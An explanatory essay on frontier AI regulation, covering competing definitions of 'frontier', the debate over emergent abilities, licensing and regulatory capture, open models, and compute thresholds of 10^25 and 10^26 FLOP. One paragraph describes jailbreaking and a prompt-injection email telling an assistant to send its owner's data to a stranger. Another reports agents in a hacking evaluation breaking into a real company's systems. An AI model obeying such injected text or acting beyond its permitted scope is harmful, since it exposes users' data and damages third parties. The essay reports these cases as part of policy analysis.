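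A relative definition of the frontier covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, while a risk-based definition covers every model above a certain level of risk. The two definitions can cover the same models at first and different ones later.

Suppose the best model of 2024 can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and by 2027 there are twenty better models. Under a relative definition, the 2024 model no longer counts as a frontier model, because newer models have surpassed it. It still counts under a risk-based definition, because it can give an amateur the same help as before. Any newer model that offers that help also counts, so the category grows. Toner and Fist note that it would eventually include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what people normally mean by a frontier.

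Because the category was based on risk, Anderljung and colleagues expected that a model might also stop qualifying if society's defences improved. A model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, is less of a threat once defenders have found and fixed those flaws.

Relative definitions also differ in how close to the lead a model has to be. Toner and Fist call the strictest version a "thin" frontier, made up only of models with unprecedented capabilities or scale. A "thicker" frontier also moves over time but includes some models slightly behind the best. To see the difference, imagine that everyone agrees on one test of general ability, that the three most capable models score 90, 80 and 70, and that a company is about to release a model that scores 82:

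- Under the White House's July wording and the Forum's definition, the new model is not a frontier model, because it would have to score more than 90. Both describe a thin frontier.
- Under Shevlane and colleagues' definition, it is one if it is also different enough from the others, because the average of the three is 80. This frontier is thicker.
- Under the UK's definition, the answer depends on whether "today's most advanced models" means all three or only the one that scores 90.
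- Under the White House's September wording, it is in scope if the company's own best model so far scores less than 82.

In reality there is no single agreed test, which makes every one of these answers less certain.

Toner and Fist thought a relative definition was the more feasible basis for regulation. A government could use it to learn about the most advanced models without first establishing that they were dangerous. The disadvantage is that a model can still be dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. They accepted that governments would probably also need to deal with dangerous models that were older or narrow, though perhaps under different rules. They regarded the treatment of models like AlphaFold as an open question.

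Another problem with a risk-based definition is that it may cover no systems at first. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance, although these systems were already causing significant harm. Anderljung and colleagues largely agreed about the coverage, since they did not think any existing general-purpose model was dangerous enough to qualify. But they saw rules for frontier AI as one part of a broader policy and also wanted governments to deal with present harms. The Institute's objection is therefore stronger against a government that regulates only frontier AI than against the definition itself.

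### The definitions applied to five models

The table shows how the six definitions apply to five models as they stood at the start of November 2023. Llama 2 was Meta's language model, which anyone could download. The answers for the Forum's definition follow its literal wording.

| Definition | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | No |
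| Anderljung and colleagues | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| White House commitments (July) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK summit papers | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |

The definitions in the two rows with only "no" answers describe models that did not exist yet. The White House listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one had to surpass.

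Claude 2 and Llama 2 were probably not frontier models as Anderljung and colleagues defined the term. In their paper, published a few days before the two models came out, they wrote that no existing foundation model appeared dangerous enough to qualify. They noted that developers had explicitly tested for some dangerous capabilities, citing OpenAI's work on GPT-4, and neither new model was clearly more capable than GPT-4. The answer is still uncertain because the definition covers models that *could* be dangerous, and tests can miss things. Llama 2 is a slightly harder case than Claude 2, since anyone who downloaded it could fine-tune it for purposes Meta had not tested.

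Claude 2 has a "yes" in the UK row because the government named the models underlying Claude as examples of frontier AI. The Declaration gives no examples, so Claude 2's status under it depends on whether the model had to match GPT-4 or only the leading models as a group.

Some definitions include models that are behind the most capable ones, but none of these specifies how far behind a model can be, so it is unclear whether Llama 2 qualifies. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) predicted that open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". That suggests officials would have left Llama 2 out, but they did not name it.

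The UK's definition of frontier AI conflicts with its examples in the case of GPT-3.5. The government described the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a substantial advance. GPT-3.5 had scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. GPT-3.5 therefore did not match the most advanced models. But the government also gave the language models "underlying ChatGPT" as examples of frontier AI, and the free version of ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 in October 2023.

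Annex A leaves some doubt about whether even GPT-4 counted as frontier AI. It lists better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy among the improvements that future systems would need to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". This is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on matching today's best models, which those models do automatically. The annex may be using "general-purpose" to mean an ideal that no existing model had reached.

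Only the Declaration leaves it unclear whether AlphaFold was at the frontier. Toner and Fist thought an advanced form of AlphaFold could pose serious risks, which might be enough to meet the Declaration's wording, "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", but the 2023 version was mainly a tool for biologists.

### Where exams come in

None of the six definitions mentions an exam, a benchmark score or performance at the level of a human professional, so GPT-4's exam scores did not make it a frontier model under any of them. If GPT-4 had failed the bar exam but been otherwise the same, every answer in the table would be the same. A weaker model trained specifically to pass the exam would not have become a frontier model by passing.

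Exams appear elsewhere in these documents as evidence of what models could do or how fast they were improving. In a footnote arguing that AI might advance faster than people expect, Anderljung and colleagues cite two posts by the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave GPT-4 his midterm exams and awarded it an A. The UK government's discussion paper lists high scores on school and undergraduate exams among the abilities of frontier AI, and its timeline of recent achievements includes a passing score on the US medical licensing exam. Annex A qualifies this evidence, noting that models could pass exams that required problem-solving but often failed at simple problems.

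Exam results could still help someone apply a definition. Deciding whether a model is "highly capable" or matches the best existing models requires measuring its abilities, and exams are one way to do that. They are less useful for answering Anderljung and colleagues' question about danger.

Participants at Toner and Fist's workshops suggested that a legal definition could combine a compute threshold with scores on particular benchmarks, either broad ones or tests for dangerous capabilities. Other suggested criteria were the money or energy used to develop the model. A regulator could also consider how widely society depended on the model, much as the EU has special rules for online platforms with very large numbers of users. Toner and Fist thought none of these criteria was perfect alone, and that a regulator would have to keep updating whichever ones it chose.

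## Why were frontier models said to need rules of their own?

Many of the AI rules that governments were considering in early 2023 depended on where people used a system, with stricter duties in settings such as policing. Anderljung and colleagues argued that these rules would miss some of the worst risks from the most capable general-purpose models, because a model could become dangerous before anyone had chosen a use for it. They wanted rules to apply from development onward. Their points about misuse and how quickly models spread were well supported even then. Their claim that dangerous abilities can arrive without warning is more contested, and in 2023 they had no sufficiently dangerous model to cite as an example.

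### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. The next generation of foundation models could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety.
2. Such capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers can fail to notice them.
3. Once a model is in wide use, nobody can reliably prevent people from misusing it.
4. Capabilities spread quickly to people whom no regulator can reach.
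5. Therefore, rules that apply only to particular uses come too late, and some rules have to apply during development and before release.

The premises support one another. If developers could predict a model's abilities, they could avoid building a dangerous model. If safeguards worked reliably, a dangerous ability would matter less. If models did not spread beyond their developers' control, a company that found a problem late could withdraw its model.

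Anderljung and colleagues had plenty of evidence about misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users kept finding prompts that got round this training, a practice called jailbreaking. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email that looks harmless to the owner of an inbox might contain instructions for an AI assistant to send the owner's data to a stranger. Better engineering might fix some of this, but whether an output is harmful can also depend on who wants it. A propagandist could use a model for disinformation by asking for the same copywriting that a company uses in its internal messages.

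The white paper's discussion of how models spread starts with cost. Training one of the most advanced models took tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished model was vastly cheaper, so far more people could afford to misuse a model than to make one. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA when it announced the model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had built Gopher, which beat GPT-3 on a wide range of benchmarks. A Stanford team spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers.

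These cases are not equally strong. The LLaMA leak gave outsiders the model itself, and nobody could take it back. The Stanford model was a much weaker copy, and according to a footnote, the method failed to match the larger model's capabilities. Gopher came from one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, so it is weak evidence of what criminals could do. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical.

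### Standards, visibility and compliance

The white paper proposes three building blocks for regulation:

- **Safety standards.** Developers, researchers, ethicists and consumer representatives would work out what a responsible developer should do, and regulators could later make the standards binding.
- **Visibility for regulators.** Governments would learn what companies were building through disclosure, reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
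- **Compliance.** The options run from voluntary certification, through an authority that can publicly name and fine offenders, to licences.

The paper suggests a first set of standards, under which developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably they can control it, let outside experts examine it, and base the release decision on the results. They would keep checking the model after release, for example every three months. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no special restrictions. A developer might release an assistant that could help develop vaccines but could also be used to make pathogens more dangerous, with strong safeguards. If a model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

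Licensing drew the most criticism, although the proposal was conditional. A company would need permission to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug, and it might also need permission to train one. Anderljung and colleagues compared a training licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. They considered requiring one because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally while still testing them. But they thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the systems of the day. Their summary for GovAI listed whether a licensing regime was "warranted and feasible right now" among the open questions.

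### Do abilities appear without warning?

The most technical premise is the one about unexpected capabilities, and researchers have argued over it ever since.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters, so they can predict a large model's loss quite well by training a series of small ones. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could predict them by extending the trend from the small models. Examples include unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock).

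A model's loss can fall smoothly even if it gains some skills suddenly, because loss is an average over a huge amount of text. Very little of that text is arithmetic, so a model could go from failing at sums to doing them well while its loss barely changed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation: many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. In their simple mathematical model, loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, and the chance p of getting one token right rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose that a task needs n tokens and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, its score is about pⁿ. If the researcher instead counts wrong tokens, the average is about n(1 − p). The difference is easy to see for sums with five-digit answers,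 treating each digit as one token:

| Chance that each digit is right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The models appear to gain a skill suddenly in the middle column, but the last column shows the same models improving steadily. Small tests exaggerate the apparent jump. A model that gets each digit right 25% of the time will get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability at all.

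Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which give no credit for being close. The team also deliberately produced "emergence" in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network labelled several images in a row correctly.

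An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable large models. The paper's limitations section is more cautious, claiming only that some of the reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models cannot have them. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence either.

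Anderljung and colleagues had seen an early version and replied in an appendix. They argued that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since people judge a self-driving car by whether it crashes. They also argued that a smoother measure helps forecasters only if they know which one to use. For example, a model's wrong answer to a sum could be scored by how close the number is to the right one or by how few mistakes the model made in its method, and the two scores can lead to different forecasts.

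The first reply is valid but incomplete. Many harmful projects require a long series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. If a model gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, it completes all ten in about 11% of attempts, and at 95% it completes them in about 60%. People can notice errors and repeat a step, which makes the jump less steep. The jump still matters to someone worried about misuse, whatever causes it. But anyone who had measured the individual steps would expect it, so the dispute is about whether researchers can find the right thing to measure beforehand.

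### What later studies found

Schaeffer returned to the problem with a larger team in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. The team first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. On one science benchmark, this measure rose reliably with training compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options on the question, the share fell to 40%.

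A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, so a larger model can give the right answer a higher probability than a small model does and still get the question wrong. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It would pick the right answer. A larger model might give them 6% and 8%, and it would pick the wrong one.

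This finding weakens a remedy from the 2023 paper, which had made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, a measure that gives partial credit for a model's confidence. The 2024 team found that the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, so a smooth curve can still be hard to predict. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

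*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found more direct support for emergence. On certain tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a particular level, after which they began to improve. This happened with continuous measures as well as all-or-nothing ones, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. If all of a developer's models are still above that threshold, their scores on these tasks show no trend from which to predict the improvement.

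Very small models provide further evidence. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* describes "grokking", in which a network with about 100,000 parameters first memorises the arithmetic examples in its training data and then, after much more training, abruptly learns the general rule. Researchers can examine such a small network closely enough to tell memorising from learning the rule, and the paper presents this as a sign that some sudden gains reflect a real change inside the model. It also cites work suggesting that part of the structure was already present during memorisation. However, grokking occurs within one training run on a single artificial task, which is very different from a large model acquiring a new skill.

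Forecasting has had mixed results since then. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 25 sets of training data in which forecasting worked better. In that study, measures based on probabilities, taken from models with 0.01% of the target compute, made results on several standard benchmarks over 80% predictable. These benchmarks were well-known tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding, and researchers had plenty of data to find a measure that worked. No one has comparable data for most dangerous capabilities.

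So abilities probably jump suddenly less often than the charts of 2022 suggested, but developers still can't reliably say when a particular one will become good enough to use. That uncertainty is enough to support the white paper's argument. An ability that grew steadily can still surprise a developer who never tested for it, and nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything. Years after GPT-3's release, users found a string of characters that made it malfunction. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* similarly argues that unpredictability is a reason to test in stages as models grow, and adds that it does not settle whether anyone should build larger models.

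### From ability to danger

A regulator could not identify dangerous models from benchmark scores alone, even if it could forecast the scores perfectly. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would be otherwise. A model could answer every question on a virology exam and add little risk if the same answers were in textbooks. Another might score lower but add more risk because it was very good at helping a beginner find out why an experiment had failed.

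The white paper expected the size of a training run to be a rough guide to a model's danger, because more compute tends to bring broader and deeper abilities. But by its own account, no broadly capable model had yet reached the level of danger it was concerned about, so it inferred the link between compute and danger from the link between compute and ability. Tests for dangerous capabilities were also at an early stage. They relied mostly on specialists probing each model in their own way, and the paper called for more standardised tests that depended less on the tester's judgement.

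One early warning came from a group that connected a language model to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and reported that in some cases the model would plan the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. But the case for regulation rested on models that did not yet exist. In the GovAI summary, Anderljung and colleagues call the probability that the next generation would be dangerous "ambiguous", but high enough to justify targeted rules.

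Arguing from a prediction is reasonable when the risk is severe, especially when setting up a regulator takes years and training a model takes months. But people can repeat the argument forever, because if one generation of models turns out to be harmless, they can say the next will be dangerous. Reporting duties and better tests would be useful even if the prediction was wrong, and they would help to show whether it was. If it was wrong, a licensing system would be a much more expensive mistake.

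### Present harms

Some critics thought that talk of future catastrophe distracted governments from damage that AI was already doing. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice. Many of these harms come from systems far less advanced than frontier models, so rules for frontier models would not address them.

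Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to deal with present harms, and thought that most of their first safety standards would suit existing models. This answers the charge that they considered present harms unimportant, but not the worry about attention. Ministers and officials have limited time, and a document that recommends a balanced programme may not influence which part they take up.

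### Large companies and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The white paper invited suspicion of this because of who wrote it. Four of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft, and Shavit worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six people named first, who made the main contributions, worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. The paper notes that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by anyone's employer. In the GovAI summary, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that company involvement raises concerns about bias, and call this suspicion "healthy".

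Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an AI research and teaching group, gave feedback on the white paper. Four days after it came out, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. In May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had made a related point in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, writing that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. If that is right, leaving the most powerful models with a few licensed companies could increase the main risk.

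In the GovAI summary, Anderljung and colleagues expected a frontier model to need at least hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, so the rules would fall on a handful of rich companies and put few or no burdens on anyone else. This argument works fairly well for a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, but less well for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. The white paper therefore suggests subsidies for smaller organisations.

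Anderljung and colleagues concede most of the underlying risks. They write that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, that governments could abuse their new powers, that regulation could slow useful innovation, and that companies might move to countries with weaker rules. To guard against regulatory capture, they propose making former regulators wait before working for companies they regulated, using independent experts, and seeking early input from academia and civil society. These precautions are sensible, but each depends on a government having AI experts who don't need the industry for information or their next job.

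The authors' affiliations are a good reason to check the argument, but they can't show that it is wrong. Anyone can examine the evidence on jailbreaks or leaked weights. The affiliations matter more for the choice of remedy, because the paper relies on judgement there and licensing might benefit established companies.

### Open models

Anyone can download an open model and run or change it without the developer's permission. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. For frontier models, though, they suggest it may be prudent to wait until they can be released safely, just as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

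The comparison with a security embargo is imperfect, because an embargo ends when the fix is ready, usually within a known period, while nobody knows when or whether a dangerous model will become safe to release. The developer of an open model also can't correct a mistake once others have copies, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can add a safeguard or switch the model off.

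The rules might also burden open models well below the frontier. The white paper notes that someone could take an open model just under a compute threshold and train it further until it passed the threshold. As one possible solution, it suggests minimal requirements for open models trained with ten or a hundred times less compute. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those requirements could start at 10^24, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of few or no burdens outside a handful of companies.

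Howard describes the choice as a balance between defending society and empowering society to defend itself. The choice depends largely on whether wide access to a given ability helps attackers more than defenders. Anderljung and colleagues treat that as an open question, and the answer may differ between fields, since people's vulnerability to a new virus can't be fixed quickly, as software flaws often can.

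### The word itself

Gina Helfrich argued in a 2024 paper on the term that "frontier AI" is a form of hype. The complaint has some force, because a frontier is where pioneers go, so a company that accepts special duties as a "frontier developer" also gets a flattering description of itself. The white paper's definition adds to the flattery by linking great ability with great danger.

The history of the phrase suggests that it was not coined for promotion. Nerlich (2023) searched a large database of academic articles for "frontier AI" and found only nine results, the earliest from 2019. In that article, Chinese researchers discussed the ethics of "frontier AI research" in medicine, using the phrase just to mean new and advanced work.

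The main defence of the term is that people need some word for the leading models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that AI governance should not focus only on them. A plainer phrase, such as "most capable models", would serve the same purpose and sound less glamorous. Using it would not change the arguments about present harms or licensing, which concern what governments do with the category.

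### The prediction three years later

By 2026, companies had released several generations of models since the white paper, and the evidence on severe risk pointed in different directions.

The worry now looks much less speculative in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, now tests whether they can attack simulated computer networks. These tests can show what a model can do, but not how much harm the public could do with it.

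In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The break-in was far less serious than the global disruption that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. But it happened during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only to how customers use a model would not have covered it.

The evidence is much weaker for the first danger on the white paper's list, that AI could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, than for the danger from hacking. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of whether AI models helped novices with practical laboratory work, and found no significant effect. That result counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025, two years after the white paper, had already made laboratory skill unnecessary. The trial can't rule out a small benefit, and it did not test the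 models of 2026.

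## Why did rule-makers measure the frontier by training compute?

Rule-makers chose training compute mainly because a developer can work it out before building a model, whereas exam scores and tests for dangerous capabilities require a finished one. For rules that apply during development, Anderljung and colleagues suggested looking at the data, algorithms and compute that go into a model.

Compute is a count, which makes it easier to write into a law than data or algorithms, whose quality no single number describes. Scholars, AI companies and governments have all backed compute thresholds, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls compute "the common initial metric" for finding models that need more oversight.

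### Why compute suits a legal rule

Even some people who doubt the measure see the appeal of a clear number. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, questions whether FLOP is the right metric but accepts that rules covering only some models need clear criteria. It argues that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), both then at GovAI, makes the fullest case for compute. It notes that companies plan their largest training runs carefully, because a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. The EU's AI Act makes the same assumption. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's introductory text says developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning.

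Outsiders can also check a developer's training compute figure. A cloud company knows how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's model or data. Bas's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a proposal for the EU from late 2023, adds that very few cloud companies have data centres large enough for frontier training, so a regulator would need to watch only a handful. An auditor could compare a developer's budget and chip logs with the size of its model. A surprisingly good model from a small reported training run would be a reason to look more closely.

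Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on one benchmark without making it much worse at anything else. But if the developer cuts training compute and keeps the same methods, the model will be less capable overall, and probably less dangerous too.

Finally, compute costs money. Toner and Fist wrote in 2023 that the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule aimed at them would automatically exempt smaller developers. This exemption weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the main run, at a rental price they call optimistic. They cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the same run would cost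 about $7 million seven years later.

### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

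For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, about the size of the largest Llama 2 model, the estimate is:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of 10^26. To get near 10^26, a developer could train a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP

By this calculation, the run falls 1% short of 10^26, so a rule for models above that threshold would not cover it. But the formula is not accurate to within 1%, and the method of counting could decide whether the rule covers a run this close to the threshold. People outside the industry did similar sums when the US executive order came out. In an online discussion headed *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, one commenter tried 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, and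 got 9 × 10^25.

The formula also shows why the number of parameters is a poor substitute for compute. A developer can halve the parameters, double the tokens and use the same amount of compute.

A second method calculates training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which Bas gives as usually 30% to 40%. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At 35% of that speed, ten thousand of them would need almost three years to reach 10^26 operations. The European Commission (2025) lists both methods in its guidelines for developers.

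Outsiders often have to guess some of the inputs needed to calculate a model's training compute. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so the usual figure of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP is an estimate by Epoch AI.

### How well compute predicts ability

The case for a compute threshold depends on larger training runs producing more capable models. As evidence, Anderljung and colleagues cited research on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute. These are power laws, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, a reduction of about 11%.

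Models with a lower loss usually perform better on practical tasks. Bas reproduces a chart from a 2023 study by Owen that shows a strong correlation between training compute and benchmark performance. Comparisons like this may overstate the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have better data and algorithms as well as more compute.

The white paper acknowledged that the correlation had exceptions. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though some of these results later reversed with even larger models. Besides the uncertainty about sudden new abilities, nobody knew how long developers could keep increasing training compute so quickly. Heim and Koessler estimated that it had grown about fourfold each year since 2010. Anderljung and colleagues thought this growth might be unsustainable, but still expected the most capable models to need vast amounts of compute.

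The evidence linking compute to capability is mostly about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the link for pre-training as somewhat well studied, and the effect of compute used later, in further training or while answering questions, as much less certain.

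A compute threshold doesn't require a precise relationship between compute and capability if the models on either side of it used very different amounts of compute. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is very likely to be more capable than one from the same period trained with 10^24. But if two models used 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the smaller run could easily have produced the better model, and with a threshold between them, the rule would apply only to the larger one.

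### Where 10^26 came from

The white paper of July 2023 is an early source for the 10^26 figure, which it used in two ways. It first suggested that a regulator could treat any foundation model above some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. A few paragraphs later, it proposed exempting every model below a threshold, again giving 10^26 as an example. The second rule differs from the first because a model above the threshold would still have to meet some other test before the law covered it.

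The number is only an illustration in both places. Anderljung and colleagues included no calculation showing that danger begins at 10^26. They estimated that training at that level would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. They wanted the exemption to reassure small companies and universities that the rules would not apply to them.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold at the same figure. There seems to be no public record of how the order's drafters arrived at it. The closest thing is a remark by Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, that the FLOP metric emerged in "good faith" before the order, but this doesn't explain the choice of figure.

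The drafters may have taken the number from the white paper, which had appeared less than four months earlier and came from people with good access to policymakers. They could also have reached it independently. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so anyone looking for a round number above the compute used for the best existing model would probably have chosen 10^26, nearly five times as much. Heim and Koessler say the order's threshold was designed to capture future models.

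Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored a 2024 California bill, gave a clearer reason for using the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He wrote that it would exempt many models from safety testing because the evidence showed they could not cause critical harm. He added that developers had tested the models then available for very hazardous abilities. By his argument, the threshold marked the limit of what developers had tested. To be covered, a model also had to have cost at least $100 million to train, close to the white paper's estimate for a run of that size.

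### Why the EU chose 10^25

In the autumn of 2023, EU negotiators were looking for a way to single out the most capable models. Bas proposed starting at 10^24 FLOP, which would have covered about ten models from seven organisations. He thought 10^23 would be too low, because it would add about twenty more, including open models such as BLOOM whose developers probably couldn't afford to comply. He also advised against fixing any number in the law itself.

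The table gives Epoch's estimates for four models, as Bas reported them, and compares each with the two thresholds that governments adopted.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 73% | 7% |
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 26% | 3% |

By 6 December, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) included a threshold of 10^25. The article that sets the threshold does not explain the choice. When negotiators reached a preliminary deal days later, *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reported that, according to experts, only GPT-4 would automatically qualify. Claude 2 and PaLM 2 were below the threshold, though the White House had named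 both as part of the industry frontier that July.

The Commission later wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold was meant to "capture the most advanced models", and that reaching it would cost tens of millions of euros. That explains the aim, but not why the threshold should be 10^25 instead of, say, 5 × 10^24, which would have included PaLM 2.

According to Techcom's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission also claimed that legislators had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would qualify. Developers would have to assess their own models. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* complained that this left it completely unclear who the strictest rules were for. Setting a threshold to capture the current frontier would seem to require some idea of which models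 were at it, though the negotiators may have left that question to their technical advisers.

The EU's wording could explain why its threshold is a tenth of the American one, though no document seems to give this explanation. The compromise text defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A threshold meant to include models that match GPT-4 has to be lower than GPT-4's own compute, and 10^25 is about half of it. The US order targeted models that would go beyond GPT-4, so its threshold had to be higher.

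Deutsch and ABC News each misreported both figures as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, instead of total operations for the whole training run. The US order also had a separate limit on the speed of computing clusters, which may have caused some of the confusion.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the quantities had no other connection, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on people, including how many want to misuse the model and how well society can cope with an attack or a failure.

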